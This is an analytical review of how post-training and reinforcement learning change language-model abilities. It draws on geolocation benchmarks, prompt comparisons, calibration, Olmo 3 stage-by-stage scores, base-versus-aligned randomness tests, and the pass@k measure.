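All four groups tested their models on IM2GPS3K, a standard set of about 3,000 Flickr photographs. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each model placed within a given distance of the true location, before and after training. A dash means the group did not report the figure.

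| Trained model | Starting model | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLOBE | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | – | 32.5 → 40.2 | 43.1 → 56.2 | 59.0 → 71.5 | – |
| Geo-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.0 → 14.2 | 26.0 → 41.3 | 46.1 → 58.4 | 64.8 → 73.1 | 77.5 → 85.1 |
| GeoAgent | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | – | 21.9 → 40.8 | 29.9 → 58.6 | 43.1 → 76.2 | 60.7 → 89.9 |
| GeoLocSFT | Gemma 3 27B | 7.0 → 8.8 | 27.5 → 32.7 | 42.1 → 47.2 | 60.3 → 65.8 | 77.5 → 82.3 |
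| GeoLocSFT | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2.8 → 2.2 | 19.3 → 21.0 | 34.4 → 38.8 | 55.0 → 62.0 | 68.2 → 77.9 |

### How much the training added

The reported gains from training range from 2 to 19 percentage points in the share of photographs placed within 25 km of their true location, but the starting scores are inconsistent. Three groups tested what was nominally the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same photographs before training, and their results range from 21.9% to 32.5% within 25 km and from 43.1% to 64.8% within 750 km. With 3,000 photographs, the standard error is less than one percentage point, so chance can't account for these differences. The groups may have used different prompts, or different methods for converting place names to coordinates and handling unusable answers, but none of the groups explains the discrepancy. Jin and colleagues also report two starting scores for Qwen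 on their own street-view test, with 20.0% of guesses within 750 km in one table and 11.1% in another.

The scores after training agree much more closely than the scores before it. GLOBE, Geo-R1 and GeoAgent all placed 40% or 41% of the photographs within 25 km, and between 56% and 59% within 200 km, although their developers had used different data and rewards. This is what one would expect if training brought each model close to a limit set by what Qwen already knew, and the group that had got the lowest scores from Qwen before training saw the largest improvements. Three similar results could still be a coincidence. Any limit at 25 km didn't come from the photographs, since GPT-4.1 placed 46.9% of them within that distance when Li and colleagues tested it.

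A fairer estimate compares the trained models with the best "before" figure that any of the three groups obtained at each distance. By that standard, training added 8 or 9 points at 25 km, 10 to 12 points at 200 km and 7 to 11 points at 750 km. These gains are useful but much smaller than GeoAgent's apparent gain of 33 points at 750 km. A better prompt for the original model might reduce these estimates further.

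Geo-R1 also applied its method to InternVL3-8B, another open model, and tested both it and Qwen on 6,152 images from 396 cities. Median error fell from 357 km to 84 km for InternVL, but only from 87 km to 69 km for Qwen. InternVL's accuracy at naming the city rose from 15% to 31%, almost level with Qwen's, which rose from 28% to 33%. The same training therefore seems to have helped InternVL much more than Qwen, so a result from a single model is weak evidence of what post-training adds in general.

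On the same test, GPT-4o had a median error of 88 km and o3 had a median error of 8 km, a difference of only 5% in GeoGuessr points. Geo-R1 did slightly better than GPT-4o but much worse than o3. Geo-R1's developers attribute o3's lead to its size and its reinforcement learning, but nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effects of the two.

### New knowledge or better use of old knowledge

Li and colleagues tested the original Qwen and the finished GLOBE on their own set of 12,000 photographs. Qwen named the right city 37.2% of the time and GLOBE 53.2%. When they repeated the training without the reward for naming the right place, city accuracy still rose to 49.1%, about three-quarters of the full gain. The model improved this much without being rewarded for correct locations, so it probably had most of the necessary knowledge already.

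However, the reward for mentioning things in the picture also gave credit for matching items in a reference explanation, and Li and colleagues had kept only explanations that led to correct locations. If a reference explanation named the city or a well-known building, the reward would still have favoured the right answer.

Small differences in this experiment also deserve little weight. As the paper defines it, the reward for whether a picture is locatable depends only on the picture, so every answer to that picture receives the same amount. Training subtracts the average reward for a picture's answers from each answer's reward, so this reward cancels out and should have no effect. Yet leaving it out lowered city accuracy from 53.2% to 50.5%. Either the code differs from the formula, or two training runs can differ by a few points by chance.

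Geo-R1 offers similar evidence with less risk of a leak, because matching panoramas to satellite images can't teach a model which town has which kind of church. Its first stage did include o3's reasoning about 16 cities, but the test photographs come from all over the world. On the matching task, Qwen started at 19.0%, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, and finished at 82.4%. So the same training moderately improved geolocation, which the model could clearly already do, and produced what looks like a new ability to match images. The matching skill may have been latent, since nobody tried hard to bring it out in the original Qwen. Even without any skill, guessing would have produced some correct answers for reinforcement learning to reward.

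Yi and Shan's results also suggest that fine-tuning helps a model use knowledge it already has. Their training set of 2,700 pictures is too small to teach much world geography, and on IM2GPS3K it helped their smaller model most at 750 and 2,500 km and not at all at 1 km. They also fine-tuned that model on 100,000 images with weak labels. On their test of thinly populated places, this left the share of guesses within 25 km almost unchanged at 2.9%, while training on the 2,700 careful descriptions raised it to 4.5%. If the model had mainly needed more facts about places, one might expect the larger set to help, though the weak labels may not have contained many facts.

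Some improvements in these papers probably come only from answering in a way the grader accepts. The Geo-R1 paper tested models on 13 simpler questions about street-view images, including "Does this place look like a big city?" The original Qwen was right 6.6% of the time. Random guessing would give about 50%, so Qwen must have used a different definition of a big city or given answers that the grader couldn't use. Geo-R1 got 40%, which is still below chance. On the question of which languages people speak at the location, accuracy rose from 5.5% for Qwen to 67.4% for Geo-R1. Qwen had named the right country for 72% of the images in the 396-city test, so it can hardly have known the language for only 5.5% of the images here.

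The case for new knowledge is strongest for GeoAgent. It placed 76.2% of the IM2GPS3K photographs within 750 km, more than GLOBE, Geo-R1 or GPT-4.1, which placed 74.4% in Li and colleagues' test. Twenty thousand street-view images are enough to learn what road markings and utility poles look like in many countries. In Jin and colleagues' street-view test, reinforcement learning alone brought the model to 58.2% within 750 km, and adding the human explanations raised this only to 60.4%. The explanations made more difference at 200 km, where they raised the share from 23.9% to 33.4%.

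After training, Geo-R1's accuracy within 1 km rose from 5.0% to 14.2% on IM2GPS3K, but only from 15.4% to 18.0% on a different set of photographs tested by the same developers. The larger gain also looks like new knowledge, but the low starting figure on IM2GPS3K may be partly due to how the developers tested the original model.

After training, Geo-R1's score for reading text in images fell from 0.461 to 0.369, although the Geo-R1 paper says that training preserved the model's general abilities, and it roughly did on many other tests. A version that skipped the fine-tuning on o3's reasoning scored 0.447, so that fine-tuning probably caused most of the drop. The test cut answers off at 512 tokens, and a model that has learned to reason at length may sometimes reach that limit before it answers, so some of the lost ability may be hidden rather than erased.

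### The long o3 prompt

Kelsey Piper's long GeoGuessr prompt for o3 seemed to show how much a prompt alone can bring out of a model. Whenever o3 got a location wrong, she asked it how it could have avoided the mistake and added the answer to the prompt. Many people tried it, saw o3 locate difficult pictures, and credited the prompt.

Goedecke compared it with a plain request on 200 images from Wikimedia Commons, the nature site iNaturalist and a photographic archive of Britain and Ireland. Most were outdoor scenes, with twelve indoor ones added to make the test harder.

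| Model and prompt | Median error | Within 25 km | Within 100 km | Within 500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, plain prompt | 83 km | 58 | 109 | 176 |
| o3, long prompt | 102 km | 59 | 99 | 172 |
| GPT-5.4, plain prompt | 163 km | 26 | 74 | 148 |
| GPT-5.5, plain prompt | 157 km | 39 | 77 | 161 |

Goedecke's claim that the plain prompt "consistently guessed closer" is a little too strong. The plain prompt put 54.5% of the images within 100 km, against 49.5% for the long prompt. That difference is about one standard error, so it could easily be luck, and the long prompt put one more image within 25 km. The medians are no more decisive, because a rough 95% interval for the plain prompt's median extends beyond 100 km.

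The test shows that the long prompt was not much of an improvement. If the true effect at 100 km lies within two standard errors of the measured one, the long prompt helps by 5 points at most and may hurt by as much as 15. Goedecke tested both prompts on the same images, so comparing the results image by image could narrow this range. Each prompt was run only once, and o3 might give somewhat different answers on another run. Even so, the result is reason to doubt that the prompt unlocked a new ability. People who tried the long prompt saw impressive results because o3 was already good at the task, and few of them ran the same pictures without the prompt.

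The difference between o3 and the newer models is much less likely to be due to chance. With the plain prompt, o3 placed 32 more images within 100 km than GPT-5.5 and 35 more than GPT-5.4, and both gaps exceed three standard errors. The images were public, so the models might have seen them in training together with their locations. Goedecke replies that the models would then have scored higher, and that the comparisons are useful anyway. The comparison between the two prompts is useful, because any memorised images would help both equally. The comparison between models is less convincing, since OpenAI may have trained o3 on more of these images than it used for GPT-5.5.

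The prompt therefore seems to matter little for o3, but differences in prompts are quite possibly why the three research groups got very different results from an unmodified Qwen. Reasoning training may explain this contrast between the models. The long prompt tells the model to follow a careful procedure, and o3 probably works through the clues carefully without being told to. A small chat model has had less training in this and depends more on its instructions.

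### The same model with and without a chain of thought

The Geo-R1 paper tested the finished model on IM2GPS3K in two modes, one where it wrote out its reasoning before giving a location and one where it answered immediately.

| Distance | Original Qwen | Geo-R1, immediate answer | Geo-R1, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 5.0% | 13.2% | 14.2% |
| 25 km | 26.0% | 27.2% | 41.3% |
| 200 km | 46.1% | 49.0% | 58.4% |
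| 750 km | 64.8% | 68.2% | 73.1% |
| 2,500 km | 77.5% | 81.4% | 85.1% |

Reasoning added 14 points at 25 km but only one point at 1 km. This makes sense if some photographs show landmarks the model knows and others show ordinary streets. The model can place a known landmark almost exactly without reasoning, which leaves nothing to improve. It may need to combine several clues to find the right town for an ordinary street, and it will rarely get within 1 km however long it reasons.

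The 14 points probably overstate how much reasoning helps. The developers trained Geo-R1 to reason before answering, so it may be worse at answering immediately than a similar model trained to do so. By contrast, the Astral Codex Ten reader who worked with GPT-4o reported that the model guessed better when it did not write out its reasoning. A fair comparison would train one copy of a model to answer immediately and another to reason first, using the same photographs and reward for both.

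Even where reasoning helps, a model's written reasons may not be what produces its answer, as the *GeoRC* comparison with experts suggested. Jin and colleagues tried to make GeoAgent's explanations sufficient to identify the location. During training, a second model predicted the location from GeoAgent's reasoning without its conclusion, and GeoAgent received a reward when the prediction was correct.

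Rewarding GeoAgent for reasoning that leads a second model to the right place barely changed its accuracy. On the street-view test, the share within 25 km went from 14.7% to 15.7%, and the share within 750 km from 60.2% to 60.4%. When Jin and colleagues used this as the only reward, accuracy fell below that of the model before reinforcement learning. Such explanations are useful if someone has to check them, but producing them seems to be largely a separate skill from finding the place. The second model is also an imperfect judge, because reasoning that simply names the town would pass. Jin and colleagues reduced the reward for very short reasoning to discourage this.

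A more direct test is to remove the clue a model cites and see whether its answer changes. Jin and colleagues did this for a few pictures by covering utility poles, text, shops or objects in the foreground. GeoAgent could still infer the locations and cited other clues instead. This may show robustness, as they suggest, but it would also happen if the model recognised the general look of a place and then found reasons to mention. With only a few examples and no count of how often the answer changed, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

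### Why recognition may gain less from reasoning than mathematics

A mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, apart from some general rules. Each step produces a new fact that the next step can use, so a model that writes more steps can get further, and RLVR can reward the long chains of thought that reach the right answer. A photograph usually doesn't contain enough information to work out where it was taken. The model also has to know where the things it sees are found, and if it never learned that, it can't derive it.

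A simple probability model shows what reasoning can and can't do here. If the clues are independent of each other for any given place, then

P(place | clues) ∝ P(place) × P(clue₁ | place) × P(clue₂ | place) × …

Suppose a photo shows a street sign in Portuguese and traffic on the left. The sign alone suggests Brazil, the largest Portuguese-speaking country, but the traffic makes Brazil and Portugal very unlikely and Mozambique a good guess. A model that has learned which countries speak Portuguese and which drive on the left might still answer Brazil if it responds immediately, without combining these facts, so writing out the clues helps. Now suppose the model has to choose between two towns in Mozambique. If it has learned nothing about how their streets differ, it will give every clue the same probability in both towns, and writing out more clues won't change the odds.

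Li and colleagues describe this limit in their own model. Mediterranean architecture, European Union flags and signs in English fit many European cities, so even correct reasoning may only narrow the answer down to a region. They suggest using reasoning to pick the region and then searching a database of local images for the exact spot. Geo-R1 gained most at 25 km, though, whereas this argument would predict the biggest benefit at country level. Many photographs must contain enough evidence to identify the town, such as lettering that the model reads only when it reasons before answering.

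A guess about a location is also harder to check than the solution to an equation. A model can often substitute its solution back into the equation, but without a map or a search engine it has little to compare a photograph with except its own memory. Yi and Shan took ten guesses for each picture from their fine-tuned Gemma. On IM2GPS3K, at least one of the ten was within 25 km for 42.6% of the photographs, compared with 32.7% for a single guess. Using a language model to find a consensus among the ten gave only 33.1%. Some of the advantage of ten guesses is luck, because they cover more of the map than one. But for many pictures the model had produced a good answer, and further processing of its guesses rarely identified which one it was.

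## The same model before and after post-training, on other specialised tasks

None of the geolocation experiments included a checkpoint from before post-training, but researchers have compared base models with post-trained versions of the same models on other tasks. The models in each comparison share their size, pretraining data and most of their knowledge, which removes many of the differences that make leaderboards hard to interpret.

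In an early and influential comparison, OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after RLHF on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams written for people (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). The base version averaged 73.7% and the post-trained version 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam abilities "appear to stem primarily from the pre-training process".

This is good evidence about GPT-4, but it is narrow. OpenAI says it did no specific training for the exams, so the result shows that post-training aimed at other things left exam scores about the same. An average can also hide gains on some exams and losses on others. Multiple-choice questions suit a base model, which only has to continue the text with one letter. OpenAI did not make the same comparison on free-response questions, because its method of collecting written answers probably favours a model that follows instructions.

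The base version also did well on standard benchmarks when the prompt contained a few solved examples. It scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and 92.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But OpenAI had included part of GSM8K's training set in the pretraining data, so the GSM8K score partly reflects training on similar problems.

On TruthfulQA, which pairs questions with popular but false answers, post-training made a large difference. The base version did only slightly better than the older GPT-3.5, and the RLHF version did much better. One question asks whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. A model that predicts text has good reason to continue with the proverb, even if its pretraining data also contained the facts about dogs, so RLHF may have changed which answer the model gives without teaching it anything. (OpenAI did not check whether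 TruthfulQA questions had leaked into the RLHF data.)

### Calibration

Post-training also made GPT-4 worse at something. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 turn out to be correct 80% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The usual summary is the expected calibration error,

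ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total.

Suppose a base model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 of its answers a probability of 0.9, and 45 of them are right. It gives the other 50 a probability of 0.6, and 30 of them are right. Its accuracy is 75% and its calibration error is zero. After post-training, the model picks the same answers but gives the two groups probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90. Its accuracy is still 75%, but its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.30, or about 0.2. A user who relied on the model's probabilities would trust the less accurate half of its answers far too much.

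OpenAI found this kind of change on a subset of MMLU. The base version's probabilities for the options A to D closely matched its accuracy, and post-training made the match significantly worse. Such mismatches can be large. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), when GPT-3.5 gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, the answer was right only 55% of the time, compared with 93% for GPT-4.

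The two kinds of training reward different things, which probably explains much of the loss. Take a group of questions that look alike to the model, where option A is right 60% of the time and option B otherwise. If the model gives A a probability of p, its expected pretraining loss is

−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.6, so pretraining favours honest probabilities. Now suppose the model earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Its expected reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1. Training for reward pushes the model to choose A every time, although developers usually penalise it for moving too far from where it started.

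The information about uncertainty may survive in another form. In the example above, the post-trained model still gives its more reliable answers a higher probability, so someone who knew how its probabilities relate to its accuracy could correct them. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) compared GPT-4's token probabilities with the confidence it stated in words when asked. The stated confidence was substantially better calibrated, even after the researchers rescaled the token probabilities to improve their calibration. So at least part of the apparent damage comes from how the tester measures confidence.

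A model can also have a low calibration error when its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 75% of the time and gives every answer a probability of 0.75 has an error of zero. *Just Ask for Calibration* reports other measures as well for this reason.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

GPT-4 is old, and its post-training did not resemble the reinforcement learning that produces current reasoning models. Olmo 3 is a better guide to recent practice, because Ettinger and colleagues published its scores after each stage of training. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored as follows, in percent.

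| Test | After pretraining | After mid-training | After training on long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average) | 48.4 | 69.7 | 61.4 |
| Code (average) | 29.8 | 39.7 | 39.7 |
| MMLU | 71.7 | 76.9 | 76.2 |

The mid-trained 32-billion-parameter model was made by merging two runs. Together they used less than 4% as many tokens as pretraining, but the merged model gained 21 points in mathematics. In the 7-billion model, mid-training raised the mathematics average from 23.5 to 59.8. Other open model families show similar jumps late in pretraining. Olmo 3's mid-training data included instructions and worked reasoning, so its base model had already had some of the practice usually associated with post-training. An experimenter who compares the finished model with this base model will therefore credit post-training with less improvement than one who starts from the checkpoint before mid-training.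 The larger model's mathematics score also fell 8 points in the last stage before post-training, so post-training is not the only stage that can reduce ability.

Ettinger and colleagues used a different set of tests for the post-trained models. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and PopQA consists of questions about facts that are often obscure. IFBench tests whether a response follows precise instructions, such as those about its format. In the table, "fine-tuned" means trained by supervised fine-tuning on example answers.

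| 32-billion model and stage | MMLU | PopQA | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, fine-tuned | 79.0 | 23.7 | 8.2 | 35.4 | 29.7 |
| Instruct, after preference training | 81.9 | 28.5 | 23.3 | 49.6 | 36.3 |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 80.9 | 25.0 | 57.9 | 54.7 | 39.7 |
| Think, fine-tuned | 85.3 | 33.1 | 66.2 | 75.8 | 37.0 |
| Think, after preference training | 85.2 | 37.0 | 70.7 | 81.9 | 34.4 |
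| Think, after reinforcement learning | 85.4 | 31.9 | 72.5 | 83.5 | 47.6 |
| Think, after longer reinforcement learning | 86.4 | 30.9 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 68.1 |

Scores on the two knowledge tests, MMLU and PopQA, changed little compared with the others. Over the chat model's later stages, MMLU rose by 2 points and AIME 2025 by 50. In both models, PopQA rose during preference training and fell again during reinforcement learning. Preference training on pairs of responses is unlikely to have taught the models thousands of obscure facts, and reinforcement learning is unlikely to have then made them forget those same facts. More probably, the models became more inclined to mention the right name during preference training, for instance by giving longer answers or guessing more often, and less inclined to during reinforcement learning.

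The last two rows give an unusually clean comparison because, after the first release, Ettinger and colleagues only continued the same reinforcement learning run, from 750 steps to about 2,300. IFBench rose by 20 points and AIME 2025 by almost 6, while MMLU gained 1 point and PopQA lost 1. The training data included tasks with precise instructions, so it rewarded the kind of skill IFBench measures, though the developers had not used IFBench to guide their decisions. Reinforcement learning evidently had a strong effect on the skills being trained and very little effect on stored knowledge.

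It is harder to say whether the mathematics gains were new abilities. The fine-tuned Think model scored 66.2% on AIME 2025, against 8.2% for the fine-tuned chat model, although both came from the same base model. The Think model had learned from about 2.25 million examples with long reasoning, many of them written by stronger models. It would be harder to argue that this many examples merely taught a format than to argue the same of LIMA's 1,000. However, the chat model had learned to answer briefly, which is a serious handicap on competition problems, so its 8.2% probably understates its ability.

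Ettinger and colleagues report no score for the base model on the second set of tests, so their tables don't show how much the first round of fine-tuning added. Several benchmarks appear in both sets, but in different forms. The base model scored 76% on MMLU, and the fine-tuned Think model, which could write up to about 32,000 tokens before answering, scored 85%. Some MMLU questions require calculation, so the extra 9 points could come from reasoning through them rather than from new knowledge.

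### Tasks on which base models did better

If reward training pushes a model towards a single best answer, it should do the most harm on tasks that call for varied answers. West and Potts (2025) tested this in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, using Meta's Llama 3.1 base models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and four post-trained versions of each. One version was Meta's chat model. The other three came from the open Tülu recipe: one with supervised fine-tuning only, one with preference training, and one with the full recipe, including reinforcement learning.

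They first asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each model. The post-trained models chose 7 far too often, and Meta's chat model chose it most of the time. By a standard statistical measure, the post-trained models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from uniform as the base models' answers. The base models also chose 7 more than any other number, so post-training exaggerated an existing bias.

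Asking for ten numbers at once made the overall distribution more even, and three of the four post-trained 70-billion-parameter models then came closer to uniform than the base model. But they did so by avoiding repeats, as people do. Every post-trained model produced sequences with no repeats more often than any other kind, although only about 0.15% of truly random sequences of ten draws from eleven numbers have none. The base models most often produced three repeats, as truly random draws do.

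West and Potts then had the models play rock paper scissors against a program that could see each model's probabilities for its next move and always played the best reply. A perfectly random player breaks even against this program. The models also played a simple version of hide and seek with seven hiding places, in which a random player wins six rounds out of seven. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

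| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, fine-tuning only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, preference training | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat model | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

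The base models came first in every column but did not play well. A model that plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly would score −25 against this opponent, and the base models did only a little better. Of the three Tülu versions, the one with only fine-tuning lost the least, which fits the idea that training on preferences or rewards narrows the answers more than imitation does.

These results are stronger evidence that post-training changed the models' behaviour than that it removed a capability. The post-trained models received plain instructions and had to answer at once. West and Potts adjusted the sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's choices are, and the problem persisted. They did not try stronger forms of elicitation, such as letting the model use a calculation to choose an unpredictable move. A base model's answers may also be random partly because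 the model does not identify the task precisely. When the models generated single numbers, every 70-billion-parameter model was further from uniform than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart, whereas one would expect an ability that grows with general competence to improve with size.

The poetry test was smaller. People compared four-line poems by the base model, Meta's chat model and the full Tülu model, all with 70 billion parameters, in separate contests for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. Each contest covered one of four subjects and had five poems from each model. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four subjects, which would happen by luck about once in 81 tries if the three models were equally good. It won no contests for pleasantness and one for overall preference. Its poems had a median rank of 10.5 out of 15 for preference, so readers mostly liked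 them less than the other models' poems.

West and Potts did not test this, but by the same reasoning base models may be better at predicting how a group of people will choose, because the right output is again a spread of answers.

### Agents and written analysis

Base models do badly on tasks that need many correct actions in a row. METR's *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements* (2024) tested GPT-4's base version as an agent, meaning a model that works on a task by issuing commands and reading the results. The base version performed poorly with METR's software and prompts, even though it had matched the post-trained version on exams.

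Formatting could account for much of this gap. Suppose an agent has to issue 30 commands in the exact form the software accepts. If it gets the form right 97% of the time, it will get all 30 right in only 40% of attempts, even if it always knows what to do. Prompts and software designed for a base model would probably narrow the gap. But agents also have to notice errors and stick to a goal for a long time, and ordinary web pages contain few complete records of anyone doing this at a computer.

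Developers now teach these skills directly. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 Instruct include about 229,000 examples of a model using tools, most in simulated environments. After fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 57.0% on a test of calling software functions, and later training stages raised this only to 58.8%. Over the same stages, its score on LitQA2, a test of questions about scientific papers that it answered with tools, rose from 47.6% to 55.6%. Without a score for the base model, these figures don't show how much the model learned from the examples, but they suggest that the later stages improved function calling less than mathematics.

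*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tested literary and linguistic analysis, reports an even larger gap outside agentic work. The base versions of DeepSeek V3 and Ministral 3 14B earned 2.7% and 2.5% of the available marks from human graders, far below their post-trained versions. Both base models answered every question but lost marks because their answers rarely contained the required analysis.

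A base model often treats a question as text to continue, so the two base models' low scores are weak evidence that pretraining taught them almost no linguistics. A few example analyses in the prompt might have raised the scores a good deal. The prompts and the limits on answer length also differed between the base and post-trained models. The scores depended on the grader too, as an AI grader gave the same two base models 7.9% and 7.5%.

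### Do the two kinds of model succeed at the same tasks?

Paired models can also be used to test whether post-training changes which tasks a model does well. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instruction-tuned LLaMA-2 and Mistral base models to produce 90 models, then compared their scores across tasks with those of the base models. The tuned models were given only an instruction, while the base models were also given solved examples. The fine-tuning used 37 language tasks, and the tests included some of these as well as tasks the models had not been trained on.

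They also trained some models to write their own solved examples before answering, then gave those examples to the base model. This separates understanding an instruction from carrying out the task. If a tuned model writes suitable examples, it has understood the instruction, and the base model's score shows how well a model without instruction tuning can do the task.

The scores of tuned and base models were significantly correlated across tasks, with additional gains that depended on the kinds of task in the fine-tuning data. Bigoulaeva and colleagues infer from this that pretraining data limit what tuned models can do, just as they do for base models. Bonial and colleagues, who share an author with that study, argue more broadly that solved examples and instructions both work by directing a model to patterns from its pretraining. They cite results on arithmetic in base 9, where models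 do much worse than in ordinary arithmetic although the logic is the same.

A correlation is weaker evidence for a limit than it may seem. If a base model scores 20%, 40% and 60% on three tasks and a tuned model scores 50%, 70% and 90%, the correlation is perfect, even though tuning added 30 points to every task. Bigoulaeva and colleagues used correlation because they thought it unfair to compare the scores directly when the tuned models had seen so much more task data. Their study can therefore show that hard tasks tend to stay hard, but not how far training can raise the scores. To find abilities that tuning added, one would look for tasks on which the tuned model scores far above the general trend.

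The study also covered only models with 7 or 13 billion parameters that had received instruction tuning without reinforcement learning, so it provides little evidence about training like that of Olmo 3 Think. For light fine-tuning, it supports the view that post-training mostly makes existing abilities easier to use.

### What a paired comparison leaves uncontrolled

Comparisons between models that share a base can still be unfair. Prompts are the most obvious problem, as the LALA results show, and they can reverse the result. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model scored 77.6%, the fine-tuned chat model 69.0% and the finished chat model 84.0%. These scores alone don't show that fine-tuning damaged the model's reasoning and later training repaired it, because the chat models received no solved examples, whereas tests of base models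 on these puzzles normally supply some. Ettinger and colleagues also cite work on reinforcement learning in which fixing the prompt template helped more than the training did.

In a well-known 2023 comparison, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continues text, played much better chess than OpenAI's chat models. This model was itself instruction-tuned, so the comparison did not include a base model, although some people concluded from it that chat training had destroyed a skill of the base model. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct could also continue a game record in standard notation, while the chat models had to respond to a position inside a conversation. Better prompts later closed part of the gap. The rest might be due to chat training, but might equally reflect differences in pretraining, since outsiders do not know how closely these models are related.

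How answers are extracted also matters, because a strict grader may fail a base model that answers correctly and then keeps writing. Bigoulaeva and colleagues scored some tasks by similarity in meaning, so that a correct answer in different words would count. OpenAI's exam comparison avoided most of the problem by using multiple choice. West and Potts discarded answers that did not fit the requested form, which was safe in their number test because every model produced few such answers.

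Developers also put far more effort into tuning the post-trained model. The Olmo team tried four learning rates for fine-tuning, ran the stages repeatedly and chose checkpoints partly by their scores on the evaluation tests. Nobody searched as carefully for the best prompt for the base model. Choosing checkpoints by their test scores also raises the final score slightly, because some checkpoints score well by luck.

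Whether post-training appears to help or hurt can depend on the details of the recipe, so a single before-and-after comparison can mislead. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo Think model further on responses by Qwen3 32B, a stronger model, its average over ten tests fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead used those responses in preference training, as the better half of pairs whose worse half came from a tiny Qwen model, the average rose to 72.9.

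Leaked test questions distort this comparison less than they distort a leaderboard, because the base and post-trained models share the same pretraining data. But the two models may not benefit equally from the leaks. Ettinger and colleagues found all of GSM8K in one set of mid-training data, yet a model trained on that data did no better on GSM8K than one trained on a cleaned version, probably because the leaked copies had a different format from the test. By the same logic, fine-tuning that teaches the test's format might let a model use leaked answers that its base version could not. Leaks in the post-training data help only the post-trained model, and the Olmo team removed examples from that data that overlapped heavily with its tests.

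With these doubts in mind, the tasks sort as follows.

| Task | Effect of post-training | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exams (GPT-4) | No difference on average | OpenAI did not aim the training at exams |
| Factual knowledge (Olmo 3) | Little change between stages | No base score on the same tests |
| Resisting popular falsehoods (GPT-4) | Helped | Possible leaks in the RLHF data |
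| Competition mathematics and code (Olmo 3) | Helped greatly | No base score on the same tests |
| Precise instructions (Olmo 3) | Helped greatly | No base score on the same tests |
| Acting as an agent (GPT-4) | Helped | Prompts and software may not have suited a base model |
| Linguistic analysis (DeepSeek V3, Ministral 3) | Helped greatly | Different prompts and length limits |
| Calibrated token probabilities (GPT-4) | Hurt | Confidence stated in words is better calibrated |
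| Random numbers and games (Llama 3.1) | Hurt | Little attempt to elicit randomness from the post-trained models |
| Poetry (Llama 3.1) | Less original, more pleasant | Only four subjects |

The entry for mathematics and code matters most to the dispute over reinforcement learning, and it is also one of the least settled. The AIME and LiveCodeBench scores are success rates averaged over many attempts. A base model that solves a hard problem once in fifty attempts would get almost no credit for it, even though reinforcement learning could make that success more frequent.

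## Sampling a base model many times

To test whether a base model can solve a hard problem, researchers let it try many times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the base model eventually solves every problem that its reasoning version solves, reinforcement learning has probably made existing abilities more reliable. If it still fails on some of them after thousands of attempts, the case that training added new abilities is much stronger.

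### Pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a benchmark score is the average over all problems. Testers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that later studies use. For each problem it is

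1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of answers the tester sampled (at least k), c is how many of them were correct, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. C(n − c, k) counts the choices that contain only wrong answers, so the fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include no correct one.

Suppose a model gets 2 of 200 answers right and the tester wants pass@100. The estimator gives 1 − (100 × 99)/(200 × 199), or about 75%. Putting the observed success rate of 1% into the first formula gives 63%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

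Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with a hundred. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied, and extra attempts help little if the answers are nearly identical.

A post-trained model can solve more problems than its base model when each gets one attempt per problem, but fewer when each gets many. For example, the base model might have a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while the post-trained model has a 90% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest.

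| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |

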